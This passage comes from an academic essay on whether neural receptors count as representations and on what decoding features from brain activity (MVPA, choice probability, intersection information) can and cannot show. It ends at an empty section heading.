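Many receptors meet the first condition in the same way. Fruit flies have neurons whose activity varies with temperature, so the activity preserves the order of the temperatures. Temperature causes the activity, and the activity helps the fly avoid extreme heat, so the neurons also meet the other two conditions. Even a cell with only two states meets the first condition. If it is off below 30 degrees and on at 30 or above, raising the temperature may turn it on but never off, so the mapping preserves order, though it loses almost everything else. Conversely, anything that meets Gallistel's conditions is a receptor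 of the kind Dretske described, since it varies with a feature because the feature influences it, and it guides how the system behaves towards that feature.

It is hard to deny that receptors share structure with what they respond to. The converse, that structural representations respond to what they represent, depends on accepting Gallistel's second condition, and the groove in the toy car is an awkward case for that claim. Somebody cut the groove to match the road, but it doesn't change if the road does, and it steers the car without any signal from the road. Morgan suggests that structural representations seem special because people confuse them with the models they use in memory and imagination, when the thing modelled is absent. Shared structure alone doesn't let a system use a model in this way, and Morgan thinks that even plants contain structural representations. He is probably right,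 but Ramsey can still draw a narrower contrast between states that a system can use only while the feature is acting on it and states that it can also use at other times.

### The system around the receptor

Ramsey's argument may show less than he claims. In a passage of *Review of Representation Reconsidered* that Morgan quotes, Sprevak (2011) remarks that being a receptor doesn't by itself make a state a representation, but the state might still count as one because of its wider role in explaining successful behaviour. Morgan makes a similar point about the fruit fly. Its temperature neurons help it stay cool, as the tree helps the person in its shade, but they may also give the fly information about where the heat is. Likewise, someone who reads a weather report to decide whether to take an umbrella also learns about the chance of rain.

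A receptor's wider role can also change what we conclude it is for. Morgan describes a neural network that Lehky and Sejnowski trained to work out the shapes of objects from their shading. Some of its units came to respond very much like the edge and line detectors in visual cortex. Someone who recorded only what made these units respond would have concluded that they detected contours, but their role in the network suggested that they were extracting information about curvature.

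Rupert (2018), in *Representation and mental representation*, describes the wider role in more detail. A state must belong to a system whose parts together explain intelligent behaviour. It must help to guide behaviour towards the thing it tracks. It must also owe this role to processes distinctive of cognition, such as backpropagation, which adjusts a network's connections to reduce its errors. Suppose a man has an internal state that tracks his acquaintance John. It helps cause him to greet John and to hand over something John once asked to borrow. If it also makes him say "Hi, John" to a stranger called Tom, one could claim that it represents "John or Tom". Rupert compares this claim to overfitting, in which a statistical model matches a few observations very closely and then fails on new ones. "John or Tom" would fit the greetings so far but would predict the man's later behaviour badly.

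Ramsey complains that the causal relations in question also occur in thermostats and immune systems, where nobody needs to mention representation. Rupert replies that electrostatic forces help explain how cells transcribe DNA and also act almost everywhere, but biologists don't conclude that nucleic acids play no distinctive part in biology. This is a good answer to the complaint that the relations are common. However, Ramsey told Rupert that his worry was instead that these relations do the same job in the brain as in a thermostat, which is to pass on an effect.

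Rupert denies that they do only this. Cells that respond to edges help a person to see a table, and the person may then put a cup on it or push it against a door to keep intruders out. The cells contribute to all these actions and are not tied to any of them. Even so, a single cell seems to do nothing except respond and pass on the result. The system it belongs to distinguishes it from a thermostat, much as a metal disc is a coin only where people use it as money. This view is reasonable, but it implies that studying only the cell and its immediate neighbours could not show whether the cell represents an edge.

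Rupert's reply to the example of the tree is less convincing. He imagines that the planter had an internal state that came to represent coolness through the kind of learning Dretske described, and that this state later contributed to planting the tree. This shows where Dretske would find a representation in the story, but Ramsey's point was about the tree, which is where it is because of a dependence on the sun and still represents nothing.

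In *Representation Re-construed*, Akagi agrees that a firing pin represents nothing, but questions whether Ramsey has described the scientists' practice fairly. On Akagi's account, receptors count as representations only in systems that investigators construe as organisms. This excludes guns, and it explains why nobody had thought of the firing pin as a representation until Ramsey raised it. But the account seems to include the flytrap, and perhaps also antibodies and the adrenaline released under threat, which Ramsey regards as further absurdities. It also makes a state's status as a representation depend on how investigators view the system, which is close to what Morgan objected to in Ramsey's account of maps.

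### Hutto and Myin's objection

Dan Hutto and Erik Myin hold that co-variation never amounts to content. They call this the hard problem of content, and they don't think that adding functions or a history of learning solves it. One of their reasons, which Rupert discusses, is that content always presents a thing in a particular way. In Rupert's example, Alex doesn't know that Hesperus, the evening star, and Phosphorus, the morning star, are the same planet. When he is invited to see Hesperus at five in the morning, he says that it isn't out then, but that he would love to see Phosphorus. A state that co-varies with one also co-varies with the other, because both are Venus. So co-variation can't capture the difference between Alex's two thoughts.

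Rupert replies, adapting Fodor, that Alex has two internal states with the same content but different connections. One is linked to the idea of being visible in the evening and the other to the idea of being visible in the morning, and Rupert thinks this is enough to explain what Alex says. It does explain Alex's behaviour, but it won't satisfy someone who insists that how a state presents things is part of its content. By that standard the frog's R may have no content at all, but the frog would still catch flies by responding to R.

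### Flexibility

Another proposal is that relays are too rigid to count as representations. Ward (2026), in *Directive representation and the Job Description Challenge*, develops this proposal for directive states, such as intentions and motor commands, which shape what a system does. Ward takes no side on receptors but argues that directive states raise a parallel problem. A trigger, in Ward's sense, is a state that reliably causes one specific behaviour. When a motor neuron in the spinal cord fires, a muscle contracts, but the firing is not a command with the content "contract". Similarly, the heart's squeezing sends blood round the body but is not an instruction to the blood.

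Ward holds that a directive state is a representation only if it can be decoupled from particular behaviours, meaning that it can bring about the same outcome through different behaviours. For example, a state in premotor cortex, an area involved in preparing movements, may lead a monkey to grasp an object with different fingers or from a different starting position, depending on the object and where the monkey's hand is. Saying that the state represents grasping explains how the monkey can grasp things in such varied circumstances. A motor neuron has only one way to contract a muscle, so describing the causes is enough to explain the contraction.

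The condition requires small changes in the state to produce small changes in the outcome. This excludes the states that keep people balanced while they throw a ball, since these contribute to throwing without determining which throw they make. The flexibility may go unused, so a state that has always led to the same grasp still counts if it would have led to a different one after the loss of a finger. An experimenter could test for this flexibility by blocking the usual movement and seeing whether the animal reaches the same outcome in another way.

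Ward sees this as the counterpart of a common idea about perception. Philosophers such as Tyler Burge connect representation with the ability to treat an object as the same despite changes in how it stimulates the senses, as when people see that an approaching car isn't growing. In both cases something stays constant while something else varies. Ward argues that this constancy is an achievement worth explaining, and that talk of content becomes useful in explaining it.

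Ward admits that behaviours are difficult to count. If beating 80 times a minute and beating 90 times a minute are different behaviours, the heart has many ways of circulating blood and so qualifies as a representation. Ward suggests either choosing which differences matter based on the purpose of the explanation, or counting two behaviours as different only if some consumer in the system treats them differently. Under the first option, whether something is a representation depends on the explanation, and Ward concedes that the second may be circular.

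Another question is where the flexibility has to be. A dimmer switch might be in a building that runs on mains electricity and changes to a generator in a power cut. Each setting produces a certain brightness with either supply, and a slightly different setting produces a slightly different brightness. If using the two supplies counts as different behaviours, the dimmer meets the condition, although all of the flexibility lies in the power supply. The premotor state could be similar. Ward says it prompts downstream activity that can adjust the grip, so perhaps all of the flexibility lies in the downstream circuits.

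If every kind of representation required flexibility, an animal acting by reflex, such as a frog whose R always produces a snap or a newborn that always withdraws from heat, would represent nothing. Ganson defends the opposite view in *A role for representations in inflexible behavior*, and recognises that the difference between representations and mere causal mediators matters especially for receptors in organisms. The earlier comparison with frogs whose R occurs at random supports Ganson's view. R causes a snap every time in those frogs too, so the rigid link can't explain why ordinary frogs eat better.

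This is a good reason to say that the success of even a rigid response can depend on information. But the argument applies to the firing pin too. If someone rewired a gun so that the pin moved at random, the pin would still set off the cartridge, but the gun would be useless. So the argument shows that both systems rely on a correlation, but leaves open whether that is enough for representation.

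### What is in dispute

Everyone in this debate agrees that representations can be wrong, but the possibility of error does not separate the frog from the gun, because error is easy to find once functions are allowed. If someone drops the gun and it goes off, the pin has moved without a pull on the trigger. One could say that the pin misrepresented the trigger, but that would only mean that the gun malfunctioned.

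Flexibility and map-like structure also don't always go together. The toy car with the groove carries something like a map, but it isn't flexible, because it would follow its S-shaped course even on a straight road, where the map would be wrong. Ward's premotor state is flexible, but the case for calling it a representation doesn't depend on its resembling anything. The two conditions are therefore different, and the philosophers who add them want to explain different achievements, such as navigating with a model of the terrain or reaching a goal when the usual movement is blocked.

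Someone who holds that causal use through information-carrying properties is enough for representation has to accept that the firing pin is a representation, or explain why a cartridge isn't a consumer. Rupert and Akagi can exclude the firing pin by looking at the surrounding system, and Ramsey and Ward by requiring more of the state. The disagreement is partly about how closely a scientific term must follow its ordinary meaning, and Rupert allows much more departure from it than Ramsey does. This doesn't cast doubt on the claim that a frog uses R, but an experiment that establishes such use hasn't yet established representation on the stricter accounts. To establish it on Ward's account, the experimenter would have to change the circumstances as well as the signal.

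## What decoding a feature from brain activity shows

Much of the evidence about what human brains represent comes from experiments that record brain activity without altering it. Researchers record a person's brain activity while the person looks at different things, then test whether a computer program can tell from the recordings what the person was looking at. If it can, they say they have decoded the feature. The most common method is multivariate pattern analysis.

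### Decoding two gratings

Ritchie and colleagues explain the method with an imaginary experiment on gratings, which are patches of parallel stripes. A person in a scanner sees stripes tilted left on 40 trials and right on another 40. The scanner uses functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which measures oxygen in the blood as an indirect sign of how active the nearby neurons are. It gives one number for each voxel, a block of tissue two or three millimetres across.

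The researchers choose a region to analyse, say 100 voxels in primary visual cortex (V1). Each trial produces 100 numbers, one for each voxel, which they can treat as the coordinates of a point in 100-dimensional space. If the two gratings affect V1 differently, the points for one grating will tend to lie apart from the points for the other.

A linear classifier separates the two groups of points with a flat boundary. It multiplies each voxel's number by a weight and adds up the results. It outputs "right" if the total passes a threshold θ, and "left" otherwise:

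w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w₁₀₀x₁₀₀ > θ

The researchers set the weights and the threshold using 70 of the trials and test the classifier on the other 10. They need separate trials for the test because 100 adjustable weights are enough to sort 70 trials perfectly even if the scanner recorded nothing but noise. They repeat both steps, holding back a different 10 trials each time, until they have tested the classifier on every trial once.

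Suppose the classifier gets 52 of the 80 right, or 65 per cent. Someone guessing would average 50 per cent and do this well only about once in 200 attempts, so the researchers can be fairly confident that the patterns differ between the gratings. If the classifier does equally well on both gratings, its answers carry about 0.07 bits of information about which one the person saw. By the data processing inequality, the patterns in V1 must carry at least that much.

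Decoding is a good test of whether a region carries information. Kriegeskorte and Douglas (2019), in *Interpreting encoding and decoding models*, point out that a classifier will do worse on new trials if its assumptions about the data are wrong. Wrong assumptions will therefore tend to make researchers miss information rather than detect information that isn't there.

The method is also more sensitive than the older practice of averaging activity over a region. If one grating raises the activity of some voxels and lowers that of others, the average may not change. In 2001 Haxby and colleagues could tell from patterns in the lower part of the temporal lobe whether people were looking at faces, even after excluding the fusiform face area, which studies of average activity had identified as specialised for faces.

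### The decoder's dictum

Researchers who decode a feature from activity in a brain region often conclude that the region represents that feature. Ritchie and colleagues call the principle behind this step the decoder's dictum. It holds that decoding information from patterns of neural activity provides strong evidence about what those patterns represent. People who rely on the dictum rarely argue for it, so Ritchie and colleagues reconstruct an argument for them.

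If a classifier can tell two conditions apart from patterns of brain activity, the patterns carry information about the conditions. And if the brain represents the conditions in such patterns, other parts of the brain must have some way of decoding them. Few people would dispute either claim, but the brain's way of decoding the conditions might be nothing like the classifier's.

Two more premises are supposed to connect decoding a feature with representing it. The first, which is close to Dretske's view, is that a representation is a state that carries information in a format that allows it to function as a carrier of that information. The second is that a linear classifier can stand in for the neurons that receive the signals. The classifier does the same arithmetic as the simple model of a neuron described earlier, so if it can extract the tilt of a grating from V1 activity, a neuron that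 receives signals from V1 apparently could too.

This last premise explains why researchers are wary of more powerful classifiers, and why linear classifiers, which can do less, seem safer. Kamitani and Tong, who were among the first to decode orientation from V1, warned in 2005 that a non-linear classifier's success might reflect what the classifier can do rather than how the neurons respond.

Even if the argument worked, it would show only that the brain could use the information, not that it does. In the earlier two-part signal, a linear classifier could read B from x₂ without error, although the consumer ignores x₂. Ritchie and colleagues think the argument doesn't work, because a linear classifier's success doesn't show that the brain can use the information.

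They expected some neuroscientists to reply that nobody believes the dictum, so they collected examples from studies and reviews. In one, Woolgar and colleagues used pattern analysis to find the "representational content" of the multiple demand network, frontal and parietal regions active in many tasks. A more recent study, *Spatiotemporal characterisation of information coding in the multiple demand network*, still uses above-chance classification to measure the "coding" of information. That word may mean only that the regions carry the information, which the measurement does support.

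### What the classifier responds to

Training adjusts a classifier's weights to use any difference between the two sets of patterns, whatever causes it. Ritchie and colleagues call linear classifiers informationally greedy for this reason. They use V1 as an example because neuroscientists already know much about how its cells respond to orientation.

Linear classifiers can tell the two gratings apart from voxel activity in V1, but researchers disagree about why. Cells in V1 that prefer the same orientation lie together in columns, and the pattern of columns repeats about every two millimetres in humans. A voxel is usually larger than that, and a typical one in V1 contains about 40,000 neurons, according to *Is neuroimaging measuring information in the brain?* (de-Wit, Alexander and colleagues, 2016). It should include cells that prefer every orientation, so its total activity should be the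 same for both gratings.

One explanation is that voxels cut across the columns unevenly. A voxel might contain slightly more cells that respond most to a left tilt, and many small biases would add up. Another is that the biases are on a much larger scale, because each part of V1 represents one part of the visual field and may respond more strongly to lines that point towards the centre of gaze. A third is that the classifier uses activity produced by the edges of the patch of stripes.

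If the first explanation is correct, the classifier's success depends on the cells' preferences for orientation, even if no neuron reads them by comparing voxels. If the third is correct, the classifier might have succeeded without those preferences. Either way, the researchers would be right that V1 carries information about orientation, but they already knew that from recording single cells. They could not have determined which explanation was correct from the classifier's score alone.

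A classifier can also give weight to voxels that carry no information about the feature. Kriegeskorte and Douglas describe how this happens when noise affects several voxels at once. Suppose voxel 1 rises by 1 for a right-tilted grating and falls by 1 for a left-tilted one, but the person's breathing adds a random amount that is often much larger. Voxel 2 registers only the breathing. Subtracting voxel 2 from voxel 1 leaves +1 or −1 on every trial, so a classifier with weights of 1 and −1 makes no mistakes. If breathing affects the blood but not the firing of the neurons, this subtraction would serve no purpose in the brain.

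The evidence on motion poses more of a problem for using decoding to find where the brain represents a feature. V5/MT+, an area further along the visual pathway than V1, specialises in motion. Most of its cells respond to particular directions, whereas fewer than half of the cells in V1 do. Yet Ritchie and colleagues report that Seymour and colleagues (2009) decoded motion correctly 86 per cent of the time from V1 and only 65 per cent from V5/MT+. Seymour and colleagues drew no strong conclusion, because the two areas may be organised differently.

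*Decoding the direction of imagined visual motion using 7 T ultra-high field* found something similar when people only imagined motion. The classifier beat chance in five individual participants for V1 but in only two for MT. It beat chance in the most participants, eight, for a broader set of areas that respond to visible motion. This is weaker evidence than the result with visible motion, because the classifier beat chance in every area for the group as a whole.

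V1 may do so well for several reasons. Wang and colleagues found a bias in how V1 and its neighbours respond to different directions, but didn't find one in MT+. Orientation may contribute too. A fast-moving object leaves a streak in the visual system, as in a photograph taken with a slow shutter, and cells that respond to stationary lines might also respond to the streak. *Direct evidence for encoding of motion streaks in human visual cortex* tested this idea with linear classifiers, which could identify the orientation of stationary stimuli from V1 and V2 but not reliably from V3 or V5/MT+. A classifier trained on V1 may therefore have an extra cue for distinguishing horizontal from vertical motion, though not left from right, because leftward and rightward motion leave the same streak.

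The comparison shows that the area with the highest decoding accuracy for a feature need not be the one that specialises in it. It does not show that the information about motion in V1 goes unused. V1 sends signals to V5/MT+, which may well depend on them.

### Features that go together

Researchers can also misidentify the feature they have decoded. In *Multivariate pattern analysis and the search for neural representations*, Gessell, Geib and De Brigard imagine a neuroscientist who trains a classifier to distinguish brain activity produced by pictures of living and non-living things. She dies before reporting her results, and a colleague finds the pictures and recordings but not the labels. All the living things happen to be small and all the non-living things large, so the colleague assumes the experiment was about size. The colleague's classifier for size works just as well, because it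 divides the same recordings in the same way.

They think real studies may face this problem. The 2001 study by Haxby and colleagues reported distinct patterns of brain activity for faces, cats and several kinds of artefact, including bottles. Konkle and Oliva later showed people pictures of objects, all the same size on the retina, and found that activity in much the same part of the brain differed depending on whether the real object was larger or smaller than a person. So a pattern that seems to represent bottles might instead represent bottles smaller than oneself, or small objects more generally.

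As Kriegeskorte and Douglas explain, a classifier that distinguishes one picture of a cat from one picture of a dog shows almost nothing about cats and dogs, because any two pictures produce different activity, even in the retina. Experimenters can learn more by testing the classifier on cats and dogs that it wasn't trained on. If it still succeeds, the region must carry information about something that cats share and dogs lack, though this might just be the shape of the ears or eyes. The experimenters could then make artificial pictures with only some of these features and see whether the classifier still works.

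Gessell and colleagues agree that further experiments like this are the right response, but argue that some other category could always fit the data equally well. They compare the researcher to the linguist in W. V. Quine's thought experiment, who hears someone say "gavagai" as a rabbit runs past and can never be certain that it means "rabbit" and not "undetached rabbit parts". The worry is sound in principle, but it applies to almost any method of finding out what a signal responds to. It is a better reason to look for specific alternatives, such as size, than to give up on decoding.

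### When decoding fails

Successfully decoding a feature from a brain region doesn't show that the region represents it. In *Single-Unit Recordings in the Macaque Face Patch System Reveal Limitations of fMRI*, Dubois, de Berker and Tsao (2015) tested whether a failure to decode a feature shows that the region doesn't represent it. They studied macaque monkeys, which have several patches of cortex that respond to faces, so they could compare fMRI with recordings from single neurons in the same patches.

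*Single-Unit Recordings Reveal Limitations of fMRI MVPA?*, by the science blogger Neuroskeptic, describes a study in which monkeys saw pictures of five men, each from five angles. The researchers recorded from neurons in four monkeys and scanned five, but only one monkey was in both groups. In every patch, they could decode the angle of the face from the scans, but not whose face it was, although neurons in the patches towards the front of the brain carried a great deal of information about identity. In one patch, called AL, the neurons carried information about both angle and identity, but only the angle could be decoded from the scans.

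Dubois and colleagues attribute the difference to how the neurons are arranged. Suppose a patch contains 1,000 neurons that respond to one man and 1,000 that respond to another. If the first group lies mostly in one voxel and the second mostly in another, the two faces will produce different patterns of activity across the voxels. If the two groups are evenly mixed, every voxel will be equally active for both men, however clearly the neurons distinguish them. Neurons that respond to the same angle seem to cluster enough to show up in the scans, while those that respond to the same person do not.

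Face identity can sometimes be decoded from fMRI. Kriegeskorte, Formisano and colleagues (2007) used high-resolution fMRI to tell apart the patterns that individual pictures of faces produced in people's anterior inferotemporal cortex, though not in the fusiform face area. But telling pictures apart is easier than recognising a person from different angles, which was possible using the activity of the monkeys' neurons.

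The result with monkeys makes it risky to conclude that a region lacks information because it can't be decoded from a scan. Kravitz and colleagues could decode the spatial layout of scenes from the parahippocampal place area, but not what kind of scene each one was. They took this as a sign that the area represents layout and not meaning. de-Wit and colleagues reply that it might represent meaning through the firing of a few scattered neurons, which the method would miss. They also caution that although neurons in the face patches carry information about identity, since they respond differently to different people, one would still have to show that other areas respond to that information.

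### The experimenter as receiver

The arrangement of neurons matters a great deal for reading a scan but much less for signaling between neurons, because a neuron receives signals through its connections regardless of where the senders are. De-Wit and colleagues think many of the problems with decoding come from this difference. In Shannon's theory, a signal passes along a channel to a receiver. In a decoding study the receiver is the experimenter, but the conclusion is usually about what the rest of the brain can receive.

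They use the example of a thermostat that controls a heater through a wire to show why the receiver matters. In one design, the heater stays on while current flows. In another, each pulse of current switches the heater on if it was off and off if it was on. Someone who measured the current but knew nothing about the heater could not tell what the current would make the heater do.

For example, neighbouring points on the retina activate neighbouring cells in primary visual cortex (V1), so V1 contains a map of the visual field. An experimenter who sees which part of the map is active can tell where an object is. But it is hard to see how a neuron elsewhere in the brain could respond to whether two V1 cells are neighbours. The map may exist because short connections between related cells are efficient, not because the brain uses the cells' positions.

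Some patients have a normal visual map in the brain but poor spatial vision. One patient, DF, has brain damage that severely impairs her judgements about where objects are in relation to each other. Another, AG, has a large blind area in the visual field, yet scans show a map that looks qualitatively normal. These cases show that patients may be unable to use information that an experimenter can read from their maps. They are less informative about healthy people, who may have a mechanism for using the map that the patients have lost.

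A classifier may also combine signals that no neuron receives together. Researchers often decode orientation from voxels across the whole of V1, but each part of the next area, V2, receives signals from only a small region of V1. A linear classifier with access to all of V1 is therefore a poor stand-in for a neuron in V2, even if that neuron also combines its inputs linearly. De-Wit and colleagues accept that later areas may combine signals from much more of V1. The classifier may be a better stand-in for neurons in those areas.

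They say that a signal isn't information unless a receiver uses it. This definition is stricter than Shannon's formulas require, but their criticism of decoding doesn't depend on it. In a later commentary, *Is information theory, or the assumptions that surround it, holding back neuroscience?*, de-Wit, Ekroll and colleagues (2019) say that they object to the assumptions people make about the receiver and the channel, not to information theory.

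Sometimes decoding only needs to inform the experimenter. Doctors may scan an unresponsive patient to find out whether the patient is conscious, and engineers may reconstruct a film from the brain activity of someone watching it. Neither group has to assume that the brain uses the signals in the same way they do.

Many neuroscientists who use decoding do consider the brain regions that receive the information. Kriegeskorte and Douglas say that a pattern of activity represents information if its function is to convey that information to later regions, which use it to produce successful behaviour. This definition is close to the philosophers' accounts of function and consumers, and nobody who accepts it should treat decoding alone as proof of representation. Kriegeskorte and Douglas avoid doing so, saying that decoding shows that a region contains information in a format the decoder can use.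 They also note that most decoders run in the wrong direction to be models of the brain, because they go from activity back to the stimulus, while the brain goes from activity to behaviour. Their definition makes clear what researchers would have to show, but it doesn't provide a new method for showing it.

De-Wit and colleagues suggest choosing a brain area that probably receives the signal and testing which aspect of the signal best predicts activity there. For example, researchers could compare how well the overall level of activity in V1 and the output of a classifier trained on V1 each predict activity in MT. If the classifier's output predicts it better, that would be some evidence that MT depends on the pattern of activity in V1. The evidence would be limited, because both areas might be responding to something else, and because fMRI is too slow to detect codes that depend on the exact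 timing of neurons' firing.

### Connecting patterns with behaviour

Behaviour depends on how the brain reads its own signals, and it is easier to measure than a receiver inside the brain. Williams, Dang and Kanwisher (2007), in *Only some spatial patterns of fMRI response are read out in task*, used this in the shape-judging experiment described earlier, where only the lateral occipital complex differed between right and wrong answers. According to de-Wit and colleagues, when someone confused one of the three categories with another, the classifier for that area often made the same mistake.

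Williams and colleagues concluded that the brain reads out the pattern in the lateral occipital complex during the task. The match between this pattern and people's errors is better evidence of use than a high decoding score, but de-Wit and colleagues ask which brain area could receive signals from the whole complex, as the classifier did. The match could also occur without the brain reading the pattern. If someone failed to see a shape properly, every later area might carry the wrong category, including areas that had no influence on the answer.

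Ritchie and colleagues add that a signal can predict behaviour even when its format is unsuitable for guiding that behaviour. Haynes and Rees found that activity in V1 predicted whether people were experiencing a visual illusion. V1 could have affected later areas that determined what people reported, without itself representing the illusion. This is a fair objection to treating V1 activity as a representation of the illusion. But if the later areas depended on the information in V1, the brain was using that information, even though it had to change the format first.

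They think a more promising approach is to compare the structure of brain activity with the structure of people's judgements. Psychologists have long used ratings of how similar things are to place them in a space, with similar things close together. Neuroscientists can make a second space by measuring how much the activity patterns for each pair differ, a method called representational similarity analysis. Fifty pictures make 1,225 pairs, so there are 1,225 differences between patterns to compare with 1,225 ratings.

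Sha and colleagues compared brain activity with people's ratings of pictures of animals and objects. In the brain areas that best matched the ratings, a single dimension accounted for most of the structure in the activity. It seemed to run gradually from less animate to more animate things, with no sharp division between animals and objects. A classifier trained to separate animals from objects could have succeeded whether the change was gradual or sharp, so it wouldn't have shown which was the case.

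Matching a whole set of similarities by accident is much harder than telling two conditions apart by accident. If a classifier distinguished gratings only by activity at the edges of the stripes, there would be no reason to expect that activity to match people's judgements about many different gratings. However, de-Wit and colleagues point out that similarities measured with fMRI also depend on how the neurons cluster. For example, the responses to two different men seen from the same angle would have looked more alike in the monkeys' scans than in the monkeys' neurons.

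Another approach tests whether the brain decides by comparing a pattern of activity with something like the classifier's flat boundary. In signal detection theory, which models how people make decisions from uncertain evidence, decisions are easier and therefore faster when the evidence is far from the dividing line. If the brain uses such a boundary, people should respond faster when the pattern lies further from it. Carlson, Ritchie and colleagues found this relationship in two studies of people sorting objects into categories, one using fMRI and the other using magnetoencephalography, which measures the magnetic fields that active neurons produce.

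Predicting reaction times from each pattern's distance to a linear classifier's boundary is a more demanding test of whether the classifier can stand in for the parts of the brain that read the pattern. The classifier learns only which category each pattern belongs to, so its training doesn't guarantee that the distances will predict reaction times. But an unusual or unclear picture could both slow people down and produce a pattern close to the boundary, without the pattern causing the delay. Researchers could reduce this worry by checking whether the distances still predict reaction times among pictures that are equally clear and typical.

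Ritchie and colleagues argue that in studies like these the information can hardly be in the wrong format, because its format predicts the behaviour. They don't claim that the results so far establish what the brain represents. Their argument gives some reason to doubt that the decoded differences between patterns are accidental, but it doesn't rule out an unused copy of the information. An area that merely received a copy of the activity guiding people's decisions would show the same similarities and distances from the boundary.

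## Tying a neural signal to behaviour

Neuroscientists can't tell from recordings alone whether a signal guides behaviour or is an unused copy of one that does, so they also stimulate and silence neurons, mostly in monkeys. In many of these experiments, a monkey watches a patch of dots, some drifting together in one direction while the rest move at random, and then looks towards one of two targets to report the direction. The task gets harder as fewer dots drift together. Cells in the middle temporal area (MT), the monkey's counterpart of the human motion area V5/MT+, carry information about the dots' direction because each cell fires fastest for a particular direction.

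### Predicting a choice from a single cell

When the task is hard enough, a monkey shown the identical display many times will sometimes report one direction and sometimes the other. In their commentary *Sensory integration dynamics in a hierarchical network explains choice probabilities in cortical area MT*, Urai and Murphy (2016) recount how Britten and colleagues found that the firing of single MT cells predicted these reports. In the earlier two-part signal, x₂ matched the output only because both depended on correlated features of the world. Repeating one display rules out that explanation because the stimulus doesn't vary.

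Neuroscientists measure this association with choice probability. Suppose a cell that prefers upward motion fires 10, 12 and 14 spikes on three trials when the monkey reports "up", and 9, 11 and 13 on three trials when it reports "down". The cell fires more on the "up" trial in six of the nine possible pairings of an "up" trial with a "down" trial, so its choice probability is 6/9, or 0.67. This is how often someone would be right if they saw the spike counts from one trial of each kind and guessed that the higher count went with "up". A cell whose firing is unrelated to the choice has a choice probability of 0.5.

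A cell can be important to a decision even if its choice probability is near 0.5. If a decision depended on the average of 100 cells whose firing rates were independent and normally distributed, each cell would have a choice probability of only about 0.545, even though together they would determine every choice.

A cell can also have a high choice probability without influencing the monkey's report. Suppose the monkey reports "up" whenever cell A is active and "down" whenever it is silent. Cell B has no influence on the report, but it shares some inputs with A, so its activity matches A's on 70 per cent of trials. B is then active on 70 per cent of "up" trials and 30 per cent of "down" trials, which gives it a choice probability of 0.70.

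*A micro-pool model for decision-related signals in visual cortical areas* describes three patterns of connection that could produce choice probabilities. The cells may share sensory input, share a feedback signal from a later area, or be connected to another cell that receives one of these. With feedback, the developing decision changes the cell's firing. In *Contribution of correlated noise and selective decoding to choice probability measurements in extrastriate visual cortex*, Gu, Angelaki and DeAngelis (2014) simulated cells that respond to an animal's own movement. They could reproduce an odd pattern of choice probabilities either by giving the cells shared noise or by making the decision rely on some cells more than others.

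Researchers have tried to identify feedback by its timing, since a signal that comes back from a decision should arrive late. In one monkey, *Neuronal and Behavioral Responses to Naturalistic Texture Images in Macaque Monkeys* found choice-related activity in V2 that resembled the early, steady kind reported elsewhere, while the time course in V1 strongly suggested feedback. But Hou, Laamerad and colleagues (2026), in *Distinct sources of decision-related signals in visual cortex*, found no reliable differences in timing between signals that seemed to have different sources.

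The researchers separated the signals by silencing cells. Two monkeys judged moving dots while the researchers recorded from visual area MT, and two others judged shapes while they recorded from visual area V4. In each of 14 sessions, the researchers injected muscimol, a drug that stops nearby neurons from firing, and kept recording the local field potential, a voltage that reflects the activity of many cells. This voltage can persist when the cells near the electrode stop firing, because signals keep arriving from elsewhere. The part of it that oscillated 30 to 70 times a second had a choice probability of 0.526 before the injection and 0.521 after it. The silenced cells could not have influenced the choice, so at least this association did not depend on their influence.

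Faster oscillations, of 70 to 150 a second, lost their association with the choice after the injection. Hou and colleagues take this as consistent with a causal role. It is weaker evidence than the result for the slower oscillations, because fast oscillations closely follow the firing of nearby cells. The drug would have removed any choice signal in that firing, including one that had arrived as feedback. Oscillations below 30 a second depended partly on whether the monkey had received a reward on the previous trial. Recent rewards could therefore affect both a cell's activity and the next choice without either affecting the other.

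### Intersection information

A signal can also carry information about a stimulus and predict the choice without the two being connected. Suppose a rat hears a tone whose pitch and loudness are independent, each high or low with equal probability. The pitch determines whether the rat turns left or right. The rat's thirst, which is equally likely to be strong or slight, determines whether it turns quickly or slowly. A signal in its brain carries loudness and thirst. This signal therefore carries 1 bit about the tone (its loudness) and 1 bit about the turn (its speed). The tone also carries 1 bit about the turn (its direction), which the signal does not carry.

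Pica, Piasini and colleagues (2017), in *Quantifying how much sensory information in a neural code is relevant for behavior*, define a quantity that is zero in such cases. They call it intersection information, and it measures the part of the stimulus information in a neural response that also informs the choice. An earlier proposal was to decode the stimulus on each trial and see whether the animal did better when the decoder was right, but the result depended on the decoder. The newer measure needs only the joint probabilities of the stimulus S, the response R and the choice C:

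I_II(S; R; C) = min{SI(C : {S; R}), SI(S : {R; C})}

SI stands for shared information. SI(C : {S; R}) is the information about the choice that one could get from either the stimulus or the response. It is defined as

SI(C : {S; R}) = max [I(S; R) − I(S; R | C)],

where the maximum is over all joint distributions that keep the observed relation between stimulus and choice and the observed relation between response and choice. The other term is the same quantity with the stimulus and choice exchanged.

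The formula takes the smaller of two terms because either one alone can be misleading. Suppose an animal presses a lever only when it is hungry and a light is on, and that hunger and light are independent, each with a probability of one half. By this definition, light and hunger share 0.31 bits of information about the press, even though a signal of hunger carries no information about the light. The second term is zero, so the intersection information is too.

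Say a rat has to report which of two equally likely stimuli it felt. A neural response R matches the stimulus on 90 per cent of trials, whichever stimulus it is, and the rat always reports what R indicates. R carries 0.53 bits of information about the stimulus. The rat's choice depends on all of that information, so the intersection information is also 0.53 bits. If the rat chose at random, the intersection information would be zero.

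A second response that exactly copies R but affects nothing would also have 0.53 bits of intersection information, because the formula uses only how often each combination of stimulus, response and choice occurs. Pica and colleagues acknowledge that their measure can't distinguish a response that helps to produce the behaviour from one that only correlates with activity that helps to produce it.

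The measure can still narrow down the candidates. Pica and colleagues applied it to recordings from 299 cells in the somatosensory cortex of rats that told textures apart with their whiskers. The rats were right on about 77 per cent of trials, and their mistakes helped to separate the texture from the choice. The number of spikes and their precise timing carried similar amounts of information about the texture, 0.0085 and 0.009 bits on average. But the intersection information was 0.007 bits for timing and 0.003 bits for the number of spikes. In mice judging where a sound came from, the amount of information about the location did not differ reliably between auditory cortex and posterior parietal cortex. But about 73 per cent of the information in parietal cortex also informed the choice, compared with 24 per cent in auditory cortex.

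A single cell can contribute to performing a task even if its response has no intersection information, so Pica and colleagues go too far when they claim that a response without this information cannot contribute. When x₂ recorded only whether A and B agreed, neither x₁ nor x₂ alone carried any information about B. Each would have had zero intersection information in a task of reporting B, even if a consumer had combined the two and reported B perfectly.

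### Stimulating MT

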